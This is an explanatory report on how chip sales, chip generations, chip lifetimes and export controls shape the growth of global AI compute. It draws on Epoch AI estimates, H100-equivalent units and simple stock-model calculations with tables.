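# How chip upgrades, chip lifetimes and access to chips affect the growth of AI compute

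## How AI compute is counted and how fast it is growing

AI compute is the processing power of the chips suited to training and running artificial intelligence systems. The total depends on how many chips manufacturers make, how much work each new design can do, and how long owners keep older chips running. Government rules about who may buy chips affect where they end up. No company or agency publishes the total, so every figure is an estimate. Many public estimates come from *AI Chip Sales*, an open database run by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI.

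### AI chips and the companies that use them

An AI model is a large set of numbers, and most of the work of building or using one is multiplying and adding those numbers. An AI chip does huge numbers of these operations in parallel. In training, thousands of chips spend weeks repeatedly running a model on example data, measuring its errors and slightly adjusting its numbers, exchanging results as they go. In inference, the numbers stay fixed and the chips run the finished model to produce outputs such as chat answers or code. The same chips can generally do either job, so one cannot tell from a chip count how much computing goes to each.

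Five companies design most of these chips: Nvidia, Google (whose chips are called TPUs), Amazon (Trainium), AMD and Huawei. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. The supply of this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip output in late 2025. Huawei lost much of its access to TSMC under US export controls and relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

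The biggest buyers of AI chips are the hyperscalers (the largest owners of data centres), such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They use some of their chips themselves and rent out the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, own very little hardware. They rent from the hyperscalers and from other cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

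Nvidia releases its chips in generations, families that share a design. The recent ones are Ampere (the A100, from 2020), Hopper (the H100 and H200, from 2022), Blackwell (the B200 and B300, from 2024) and Rubin, which began shipping in 2026. A new generation takes over sales quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, but only about 127,000 a year later, when it also sold 888,000 Blackwell chips.

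### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips would miss most of that year's growth in compute. Nvidia sold only about 12% more Blackwell chips in the later quarter than H100s and H200s in the earlier one, but each Blackwell chip can do about two and a half times as much arithmetic. Analysts therefore convert every chip into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e).

To convert a chip to H100 equivalents (H100e), Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second on its specification sheet by the figure for one Nvidia H100. These operations use numbers stored in eight binary digits, a low-precision format that developers now use widely for both training and inference. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of them per second as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100e. An A100 counts as roughly 0.3 H100e and a B200 as roughly 2.5.

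The number of chips is harder to estimate than the conversion factor. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses methods that vary by maker. For Nvidia and AMD, it splits reported revenue among products and divides by each product's estimated price. For example, about $12.8 billion of B200 sales in the third quarter of 2025, at $37,000 a chip, gives 347,000 chips, or 877,000 H100e. The estimates for Google are based on what its supplier Broadcom tells investors, and those for Amazon largely on the size of its known data centres. The estimates for Huawei come from outside analysts, who disagree widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 chips, while the paper estimates about 800,000. For most of the resulting estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom.

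Peak operations leave out some of what determines a chip's performance, most obviously memory. An H200 counts as one H100e, yet SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 against 80 for the H100, and 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth against 3.35. The difference matters in inference because a language model produces text one fragment at a time, and the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again for each fragment. This reading often takes longer than the arithmetic, so it limits how fast the model can produce text.

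Links between chips matter for a similar reason. A model too large for one chip runs on many, and they lose time whenever they wait for each other's results. The H100e also leaves out actual utilisation, so a chip that sits idle half the day counts as much as one that runs constantly. It is a reasonable unit for tracking the world total over several years, but a poor guide to which of two chips will run a given model faster. It may also understate recent progress in inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6 times in a year on an index that adds memory and links, compared with 2.6 times for peak operations.

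### Chips sold, chips operating and chips one developer can use

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A chip can't be used until it is installed in a data centre with power and cooling. If installation takes one quarter, the chips operating at the end of 2025 were roughly those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million.

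A three-month delay removes a fifth of the total because the makers shipped that much, about 4 million H100e, in the last quarter of 2025 alone. In a slow-growing industry, the same delay would remove only a small share.

The delay is uncertain. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late that year, which would favour the higher figure. But Epoch AI points out that Nvidia may book a sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer, before any cloud company has received the machine, which would favour a lower one. Sixteen million is a sensible central estimate, but the actual number could be considerably higher or lower.

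The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. Its data covered Nvidia's sales only up to late October 2025, so the later figure of 20 million H100e is higher mostly because it covers 2025 more fully. Epoch AI also puts the number of physical chips shipped by late 2025 at roughly 20 million. This matches the H100e total because weaker old chips and stronger new ones happened to average about one H100 each.

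The compute a single developer can use is a third quantity, and it can differ greatly from the compute the developer's company owns. Google owned about 5 million H100e of the chips sold by the end of 2025, or perhaps 4 million in operation. But it rents much of that to cloud customers and uses another part for internal tasks such as recommending videos. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had only about 1.6 million H100e (90% interval 1.0 to 2.5 million). OpenAI owned almost no chips but used about 1.7 million H100e, around a tenth of all AI compute in operation. The OpenAI estimate is more reliable than most because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts, from which analysts can estimate the number of chips.

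### How fast the total is growing

Published growth rates for AI compute range from 2.3 to about 6 times a year. The figures in the table below are all from Epoch AI, and they differ mainly because they measure different quantities over different periods.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of Nvidia's chips in existence | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
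| Quarterly additions, all major makers | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Quarterly additions, the surge year | 2023 | about 6× | under 5 months |
| Quarterly additions, all major makers | 2024 to mid-2026 | about 2.5× | 9 months |
| Compute stock, all major makers | 2025 | about 3× | about 8 months |

Epoch AI's lowest figure, 2.3, covers only Nvidia's chips and uses data through the end of 2024. Its totals for older chip generations fall over time, so it makes some allowance for chips leaving service. The 3.3 figure also covers Google and, from 2024, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI presents it as the growth of total available capacity, but fitted the trend line to quarterly sales, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The two figures measure different quantities, so the difference between them does not show that growth accelerated.

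The 3.3 figure also averages a period of faster growth with a period of slower growth, so it doesn't match the growth rate in either. Based on Epoch AI's January 2026 sales estimates, quarterly additions rose nearly sixfold, from roughly 90,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 530,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, they rose by a factor of 2.9, from about 1.4 million to 3.9 million.

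In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated growth separately for 2023 and for the period since. Quarterly additions of AI compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy the new H100, and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. There are signs that growth has slowed further within the second period, but Epoch AI does not rely on them because the further slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

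Figures from November 2026 fit a steady rate of growth better than a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute capacity over a year at 2.6 times. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, reaching 2 million H100e, but this was still only about 2.5 times the figure of about 0.8 million a year earlier. One maker's change of product can greatly raise or lower a quarter's figure, which is a reason to distrust any trend drawn from two or three quarters.

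The compute stock and the yearly additions to it can grow at different rates. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, from under 7 million H100e to 20 million, so additions were about 13 million. Suppose additions grow 2.5 times in 2026, to about 33 million, and no chips are retired. The stock would then reach about 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. If additions grew 2.5 times again the next year, the stock would grow about 2.6 times. With each further year at that pace, the stock's growth would move closer to 2.5 times. This projection starts from a round number and will be wrong if spending growth changes. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that hyperscalers were raising their capital spending by about 70% a year while chips became about 30% more cost-effective, which together imply that additions would grow only about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3).

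*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also reports a doubling time of nine months, but for the performance of the most powerful individual supercomputers. Their performance grew because the number of chips they used and the speed of each chip both increased by a factor of 1.6 per year. In principle, these supercomputers could keep growing even if the world's total compute did not, if their owners gathered more of the existing chips in one place.

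### Three kinds of effect

If the stock of AI compute is S today and grows by a factor of g each year, it will be S × gᵗ after t years. A change in technology, business or law can alter g, alter S, or change only who holds the chips. People often confuse these effects when arguing about AI compute, although the effects differ greatly in size.

The effect of a change in the growth rate compounds. The stock of compute grows almost sixteenfold in three years if it multiplies by 2.5 each year, but only eightfold if it multiplies by 2.0. Slower growth therefore leaves about half as much compute after three years and about a third as much after five, and the gap keeps widening as long as the rates differ.

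A one-time change in total compute does not affect how fast it grows afterwards. If every data centre owner had needed one quarter rather than two to install chips at the end of 2025, the operating total would have been 16 million H100e instead of 12 million. That is a third more compute, but when the total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it is a lead of less than four months, and the lead stays the same over time.

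Transferring compute from one company to another does not change the world total. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the deal added the equivalent of a quarter of that capacity, and xAI gave up the use of the same amount.

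## How chip lifetimes affect the growth of the total

When owners keep chips in service longer, total AI compute rises once, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. The rise is small while sales grow as fast as they have since 2024, because the old chips are few and weak compared with the new ones. If sales stopped growing, the same change in chip life would cause a much larger rise.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia data-centre chip at three to six years. Lifespan here means time in service, which ends when the chip fails or its owner switches it off. Comparing the total's growth under three-year and six-year lifespans is a fair test of how much lifetimes matter.

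### The stock model

The compute stock at the end of a year equals the stock a year earlier, minus retirements, plus additions. Suppose that additions grow by a factor of g each year and that every chip lasts exactly L years. This year's retirements are then the chips that owners added L years ago. If this year's additions are A, last year's were A/g and those of the year before were A/g². The stock is the sum of the last L years of additions:

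S = A(1 + g⁻¹ + g⁻² + … + g⁻⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾) = A(1 − g⁻ᴸ) / (1 − g⁻¹)

Only A changes from year to year, and it grows in proportion to gᵗ. So the stock after t years is proportional to gᵗ(1 − g⁻ᴸ). The chip life L affects only the second factor, which is constant over time, so a longer life makes the stock larger but doesn't change its yearly growth factor, g.

If nobody ever retired a chip, the chips over three years old would be the stock that existed three years ago, which was g³ times smaller than today's. When g is 2.5, g³ is 15.6, so these chips would make up 6.4% of the total, and chips over five years old would make up 1%.

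If owners who used to retire chips after three years start keeping them for six, they gain the chips aged three to six. Those chips are the fleet they had three years earlier. When the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, that older fleet adds 6.4% to their compute, which is as much as the stock grows in about 25 days.

The full gain takes three years to build up, and the total grows slightly faster during that time. In the table below, additions start at 1 million H100e in year 1 and grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. In the last column, owners switch from a three-year chip life to a six-year one at the start of year 4.

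| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Stock with a 3-year life (growth) | Stock after the switch to 6 years (growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 24.4 (2.50×) | 25.4 (2.60×) |
| 5 | 39.1 | 60.9 (2.50×) | 64.4 (2.54×) |
| 6 | 97.7 | 152.3 (2.50×) | 162.1 (2.52×) |
| 7 | 244.1 | 380.9 (2.50×) | 405.2 (2.50×) |

In year 7 the chips from year 1 reach the new age limit, retirements resume, and growth returns to 2.5. The longer lifetime therefore speeds up the growth of AI compute only temporarily, which data from year 4 alone would not show.

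Chip lifetimes vary, which makes retirements somewhat larger because early failures remove recently bought chips, which make up most of the stock. If every chip lasts exactly five years, the stock is 1% smaller than it would be if chips lasted forever. If lifetimes average five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years (so about two thirds of chips last between 3.5 and 6.5 years), it is 2.6% smaller. The long-run growth rate is g in both cases, as long as the pattern of lifetimes doesn't keep changing.

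### Why slower growth makes lifetimes matter more

The 6.4% figure depends heavily on the growth rate. The table shows how much compute owners gain by keeping chips for six years instead of three, and how long ordinary growth would take to add the same amount.

| Growth of additions per year | Extra compute from a 6-year life | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 2.8% | 8 days |
| 2.5× | 6.4% | 25 days |
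| 2.0× | 12.5% | 2 months |
| 1.5× | 29.6% | 8 months |
| 1.3× | 45.5% | 17 months |
| 1.0× (flat) | 100% | never |

The 1.3 row shows roughly what would happen if spending on chips stopped rising, since Epoch AI puts the yearly gain in cost-effectiveness at 30%. Extending chip life from three years to six would then add more than 45% to the stock, which is more than a year's growth.

If the industry adds the same amount of compute every year, the total settles at annual additions multiplied by chip lifetime. For example, an industry that adds 10 million H100e a year ends up with 30 million if it keeps chips for three years and 60 million if it keeps them for six.

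It would take several years to reach those levels. Suppose that annual additions grow by a factor of 2.5 each year until they reach 10 million H100e in year 0, and then stay constant.

| Years since additions stopped growing | Stock with a 3-year life (million H100e) | Stock with a 6-year life (million H100e) | Gain from the longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 6% |
| 1 | 24.0 | 26.5 | 10% |
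| 2 | 30.0 | 36.2 | 21% |
| 3 | 30.0 | 45.6 | 52% |
| 4 | 30.0 | 54.0 | 80% |
| 5 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 100% |

Even with a three-year life, the stock nearly doubles after additions stop growing, because additions in the last year of growth were much larger than the retirements of the next two years. Epoch AI similarly notes that flat capital spending could still increase the compute stock for years. Chip lifetimes determine how long the increase lasts. Their effect is small in the first year of a slowdown, so measuring it then could easily miss how large it will become.

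### What would happen if chip production stopped

Suppose that chip production stopped after a period in which compute grew 2.5 times a year. Compute growing at that rate doubles about every nine months, so half of it would come from chips less than about nine months old. Actual sales were close to this. Chipmakers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, about half of it since that spring.

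Such a young stock would lose little at first. The table shows how much would remain in service under three assumptions about chip life.

| Years after the halt | Every chip lasts 3 years | Every chip lasts 5 years | Lives average 5 years, standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 96% |
| 2 | 64% | 95% | 88% |
| 3 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% | 51% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 29% |

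If chips last five years, the stock would shrink only slightly in the first two years after the halt, and most of it would still be running after three. If they last three years, the stock would stay near its original size for only about a year. The decline starts slowly because earlier growth means that much of the stock is new. If additions had been flat for years before the halt, chips of every age would be equally common, and a stock with five-year lives would lose a fifth of its original size every year.

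Chip life matters much more in a halt than in a boom. Doubling it adds 6% to a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, but in a halt it doubles the time until the last chips go out of service. Owners would probably also keep chips longer during a halt, because many of them now replace working chips when better ones are available, and there would be nothing better to buy.

If new chips stopped arriving, operating compute would still rise at first, because owners would be installing chips they had already received. At the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million H100e were awaiting installation, so if the halt had come then, operating compute would have kept growing for another three to six months.

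The stock would still fall far behind its previous trend. After one year it would be at most 98% of its original size, whereas continued growth would have made it 2.5 times as large. After three years, continued growth would have made it 15.6 times as large. Nearly all of this gap would come from chips that were never made rather than chips that wore out. The halt would change the growth rate immediately, but the actual decline would come years later. In the meantime, AI developers could keep training new models on existing chips, so AI progress would not have to stop when chip production did.

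### Checking the model against Nvidia's chips

The model assumes smooth growth, but real sales come in waves. When Epoch AI estimated the computing power of all Nvidia data-centre chips in service from 2019 to the end of 2024, it used actual sales to test how much chip lifetimes matter.

Epoch AI started with a list of known AI data centres, which gives the type and number of chips in each and the date it began operating. It removed chips from the count when it knew an owner had replaced them. The list covers only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales, so Epoch AI scaled up the spending it could observe to match Nvidia's reported revenue, assuming that the missing data centres had the same mix of chips. It allowed three months for installation.

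It then subtracted chips that had probably failed, assuming that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The five-year mean is a compromise between recorded failure rates, which imply lifetimes ranging from about three to nine years. This left about 4 million H100e at the end of 2024, a total that had grown 2.3 times a year (90% interval 2.2 to 2.5).

Epoch AI repeated the calculation with mean lifetimes of three and nine years. The total grew by a factor of 2.3 a year in both cases. It was about 3 million H100e with the three-year mean and about 4 million with the nine-year mean. Starting from Epoch AI's central estimate of 3.9 million and using the same spread of lifetimes, the simple model gives 3.4 million for the three-year mean and 4.0 million for the nine-year mean, which round to Epoch AI's figures.

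Other assumptions affected the size of the total at least as much. When Epoch AI varied the installation delay from one to six months, the total ranged from about 3 million to 5 million H100e. Varying how fast chip prices fall gave the same range. In both tests, the total still grew by 2.3 to 2.4 times a year.

These results are good evidence that uneven sales don't overturn the model's main conclusion. They don't show how long chips last, because Epoch AI assumed the lifetimes rather than measuring them. They also provide little evidence about owners who switch off working chips, because data centre closures are harder to detect than openings.

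Epoch AI also found from this estimate that a chip generation tends to fall below half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after its introduction. Volta, the generation before Ampere, first appears in the data in early 2017 and fell below half in the third quarter of 2021. Ampere first appears in the second quarter of 2020 and fell below half in the first quarter of 2024.

Four years is compatible with half of the stock being less than nine months old because a generation stays on sale for years after its introduction, so many of its chips are much younger than the design. Once buyers switch to a newer generation, the older one's share falls quickly. Ampere's share dropped from 82% in the second quarter of 2023 to 47% three quarters later. Over those months, the computing power of the Ampere chips in service barely changed, from about 0.88 million H100e to 0.86 million, while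 that of Hopper chips rose from 0.1 million to 0.9 million. Ampere lost its lead because owners added so many Hopper chips, and retirements had almost no effect.

Hopper lost its majority sooner, roughly three years after its first sales. According to Epoch AI's later sales estimates, its share of the Nvidia computing power sold fell from about 52% to about 42% in the third quarter of 2025. The four-year rule may therefore already be out of date, although one generation is weak evidence.

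### Where the model fails

#### Uneven growth

The model assumes that additions grow at the same rate every year, but they grew much faster in 2023 than they have since, which makes the stock younger than the model implies. Of the roughly 20 million H100e that makers had sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million dated from 2025 and 5.3 million from 2024. Chips over three years old made up only about 3% of the total, even with an allowance for Nvidia chips from before 2022, compared with the 6.4% that steady growth of 2.5 times a year would give. Because this share is so small, subtracting retirements would make little difference to today's total, and Epoch AI does not subtract them from its sales totals. The small share of old chips also limits how much second-hand chips can contribute.

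Leaving out retirements would become a problem if sales levelled off. The 13 million H100e sold in 2025 will be five years old in 2030. If chips last five years and additions in 2030 are also 13 million, the new chips will only replace old ones and the stock won't grow. A forecast without retirements would still show an increase of 13 million.

#### Limited power

The model also treats additions and retirements as independent. If a data centre has no spare electricity, its owner has to switch off old chips to power new ones. Epoch AI's figures imply that an A100 provides about 0.8 H100e per kilowatt of chip power, compared with 2.1 for a B200. Keeping A100s in such a data centre, instead of replacing them with B200s, would therefore result in less total compute.

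#### Owners who cannot buy new chips

The effect of chip lifetimes on an owner's total depends on how fast its own purchases grow, which can be very different from the world's rate. OpenAI, a fast-growing user, reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But its compute grew from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, so giving up every chip it had at the end of 2023 would have reduced the later total by only about 6%.

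In China, by contrast, the Nvidia H20 and Huawei chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 together provided about 28% less processing power than those sold in the first. Sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US export controls, fell from about 362,000 units to 17,000 over that period, after the United States restricted them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 200,000 chips in every quarter of that year, although it probably divided a yearly estimate evenly, since the figures are identical.

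For a buyer limited to these chips, flat additions are a better guide than growth of 2.5 times a year. If it added the same amount of compute each year, keeping chips for six years instead of three would eventually double its total. The same change could therefore add less than a month's growth to the world's compute but be one of the main sources of compute for an owner without access to new chips.

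## What each new chip generation adds

The amount of AI compute added each year grows because buyers spend more on chips and because each dollar buys more processing power, mainly as newer chip generations replace older ones. Multiplying the growth rates of spending and processing power per dollar (price-performance) gives the growth rate of additions. If spending grows about 1.7 times a year and price-performance about 1.49 times, additions grow about 2.5 times a year, which is the rate Epoch AI estimates from chip sales since 2024.

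The match is only rough because the two inputs measure different things. The 1.7 figure is the growth in hyperscalers' capital spending, which includes buildings and power equipment but excludes other chip buyers. The 1.49 figure covers only chip prices, but it includes chips from many makers and is adjusted for inflation. Spending growth also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or grown about 1.6 times a year.

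### How much more compute a dollar buys

The price-performance figure comes from an Epoch AI study of 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch divided the total peak processing power of the chips sold by what buyers paid, so chips with higher sales count for more. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year on the fitted trend (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

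Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The H100 was much faster than the A100 but also cost much more. On the study's figures, a dollar spent on H100s in early 2023 bought only about 27% more performance than a dollar spent on A100s. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, also found that the H100's price offset most of its performance gain once they counted the full cost of owning and running the chips.

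Nvidia's Blackwell chips raised performance more than price. The GB200, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells with its own general-purpose processor, gives about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the later GB300 gives about 2.3 times as much. The two chips' share of the spending in the study rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later.

Adding up the study's quarterly spending shows that the two sources of growth took turns.

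| Year | Spending on chips (billion 2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | – | – |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1× | 1.23× |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.6× | 1.91× |

Additions of AI compute grew in 2024 mostly because buyers spent three times as much, largely on a chip design that was already two years old. In 2025, better chips contributed more to the growth than extra spending did. A single year's figures would therefore give a misleading idea of how much new chip generations matter.

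The estimate of 49% growth a year is less certain than its interval suggests, because the twelve quarters of data cover only one complete change of chip generation, starting before a flat stretch and ending just after a steep rise. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar grew by a factor of 2.5, or about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the early quarters were so flat.

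The study also uses a different unit from the H100e. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers the chip processes, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. The GB300's score implies that Epoch AI rated it on 4-bit arithmetic, where it is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200. At 8 bits the two chips have the same peak speed. Rating the GB300 at 8 bits lowers the trend to about 40% a year.

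This difference also explains why multiplying the two growth factors for 2025 gives 3.1, while Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute, measured in H100e, grew 2.7-fold. If the GB300 is rated at 8 bits, the product falls to 2.7.

Prices add further uncertainty. Epoch AI uses a single price for each chip over the whole period, except for the H100 and H200, so it misses most discounts. Google and Amazon mostly don't sell their chips, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, partly because the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. The prices also leave out servers and networks, and the performance figures are peaks from specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach.

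Epoch AI's older estimate of about 30% a year lies below the study's interval. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* supports a similar figure. The performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year while their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar rose by about a third a year. But that paper appeared in April 2025, when Nvidia had been selling Blackwell chips for only about two quarters.

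A range of 30% to 50% seems reasonable for annual growth in compute per dollar. With spending growing by a factor of 1.7 a year, the amount of compute added each year would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6. If spending stopped rising, it would still grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

### What a slowdown in new designs would cost

If the next generation arrives a year late, later ones follow at the usual intervals, and spending keeps growing 1.7 times a year, then price-performance stands still for one year before it resumes growing 49% a year. Additions again grow 2.5 times a year after the delay, but they remain a third lower than they would have been (1 ÷ 1.49 = 0.67). This loss equals about five months of growth, rather than a full year, because spending keeps growing during the delay.

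If price-performance stopped improving, the growth rate itself would fall to 1.7. The table shows both cases, with additions in year 0 set to 1.

| Year | No slowdown | One-year delay | Price-performance frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 104 | 70 | 14 |

After three years of the freeze, additions are 3.3 times smaller than without it, and after five years they are 7.3 times smaller. The compute stock is affected less at first because it includes chips bought before the freeze. If additions had been growing 2.5-fold a year beforehand, the stock would be about 2.4 times smaller after three years.

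The growth rate would also fall if every future generation took longer to arrive. At 49% a year, price-performance improves 2.2 times in two years. If chipmakers took three years to deliver the same improvement, price-performance would grow about 30% a year, and additions would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year. This would be hard to tell from a one-time delay until the second chip was also late, because the first would arrive a year late in either case.

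Price-performance might still improve somewhat during a halt to new designs, because existing chips can get cheaper. After inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought 25% more performance at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, or about 8% more each year. At that pace, additions would grow about 1.8 times a year during a halt. But the H100 may have become cheaper partly because Blackwell was replacing it, and a halt would remove that pressure on prices.

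Spending might also change. Some buyers would cancel orders if the chips were worse than they had expected, while others would buy more to reach their planned capacity. The calculations also assume the slowdown will happen, although competing chipmakers have strong reasons to keep upgrading.

### Where the gains come from

A chip does arithmetic with transistors, tiny electrical switches etched into a wafer of silicon. Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic units into the same area and use less energy per operation. Designers can also use more silicon. The H100 has one large die (a single piece cut from a wafer), while the B200 joins two of about the same size. Much of the B200's higher speed comes from the second die.

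Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and take up less memory. According to SemiAnalysis, the B200 can do 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That is about 4.5 times the 8-bit peak of the H100, which has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. A developer gets the full gain only if the model still works well after its numbers are rounded to 4 bits. The gain from 4-bit arithmetic is not included in H100e figures, which compare chips at 8 bits.

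Better memory can improve a chip even if the processor stays the same. The think tank IFP notes that the H100 and H200 use the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic. The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory around it, and the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced type. The H200's advantage in inference comes from this additional, more advanced memory.

Faster links let more chips work together on one model. Nvidia's usual H100 server connects eight chips with its fastest links, while its NVL72 rack connects 72 Blackwell chips this way. Operators can then split a large model across dozens of chips that exchange results quickly, so each chip stores less of the model and has more memory left for users' requests.

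These changes let a maker get more compute from the same wafers, memory and electricity, but the gain differs greatly between the three. The table compares an H100 (80 gigabytes of memory, up to 700 watts) with a B200 (180 gigabytes, about 1,200 watts).

| Input | H100 | B200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e per large die | 1.0 | 1.25 | 25% |
| H100e per 100 gigabytes of memory | 1.25 | 1.39 | 11% |
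| H100e per kilowatt of chip power | 1.4 | 2.1 | about 50% |

A new chip generation helps most when electricity is the scarce input. If memory is scarce, replacing H100s with B200s hardly raises the total computing power that makers can produce, at least at 8-bit precision, and most of the growth has to come from larger memory supplies. The gain also depends on which chip is replaced, since a given amount of memory supports only about half as much peak arithmetic in an H200 as in a B200.

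Better software also increases the output of chips already installed. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked the training of GPT-3, an older language model, on H100s. The chips reached 34% of their peak speed on 16-bit arithmetic in January 2024 and 54% by December. Their useful output rose by more than half, but a count in H100e would show no change.

New chips also get faster as their software improves, so their early advantage is smaller than their specifications suggest. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) repeats Nvidia's claim that software made the GB200 up to five times as fast in four months on tasks that need quick responses. That is a vendor's best case, but it shows that a new chip can start far below its peak performance.

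### Nvidia's releases and what delays them

Nvidia has brought out a new design about every two years, with an improved version of the old one in between.

| Chip | First released or sold | Main change | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | New processor, 8-bit floating-point arithmetic | 1.0 |
| H200 | 2024 | More and faster memory, same processor | Epoch AI counts it with the H100 |
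| GB200 | Last quarter of 2024 | Two dies, 4-bit arithmetic, 72 linked chips | 1.8 |
| GB300 | Second quarter of 2025 | More memory, faster 4-bit arithmetic | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 2026 | New processor and memory | No estimate yet |

Rubin shipments had only recently begun as of October 2026, according to Epoch AI. On 16 November, NVIDIA (2026) published benchmark results for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack version of Rubin, so working systems exist, but the results don't show how many Nvidia has delivered. If Rubin follows Blackwell's pattern, it will make up most of Nvidia's sales within about a year of the first deliveries.

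Memory supply can delay a launch. A chipmaker cannot sell a processor without the high-bandwidth memory that goes beside it, and new designs tend to use more of it. A B200 has eight stacks, compared with five on an H100. Memory makers also have to qualify a new type of stack and produce it in volume just as chip output is supposed to rise.

Packaging capacity separately limits how many chips can be made. TSMC mounts the dies and memory stacks close together on a base with very fine wiring, which requires specialised production lines. Larger chips take up more of each line's capacity, so a line can package fewer B200s than H100s. Both generations also need the same lines during a changeover, so a maker that wants to launch the new chip early has to give up some sales of one that already works.

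Buyers also have to adapt their buildings. The 72 chips in a Blackwell rack draw about 86 kilowatts at 1,200 watts each, not counting the rack's other parts, while the eight chips in an H100 server draw less than 6. Air cannot easily carry away so much heat from one rack, so Nvidia's 72-chip racks use liquid cooling, and owners need pipes, pumps and stronger power connections. A data centre designed for H100s may need to be rebuilt before it can take the new racks. Rebuilding delays when chips start running more than when they are sold, so estimates based on chipmakers' revenue would not show the delay.

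Even a working installation may not be ready for the largest training runs. SemiAnalysis found in August 2025 that no developer was yet using the GB200 NVL72 for them, because of reliability problems and immature software. Nvidia had been selling the chip since the last quarter of 2024, so the new generation became usable for training the largest models at least half a year later than the sales figures suggest. SemiAnalysis also calculated that a GB200 had to do 1.6 times the work of an H100 to cover its higher total cost.

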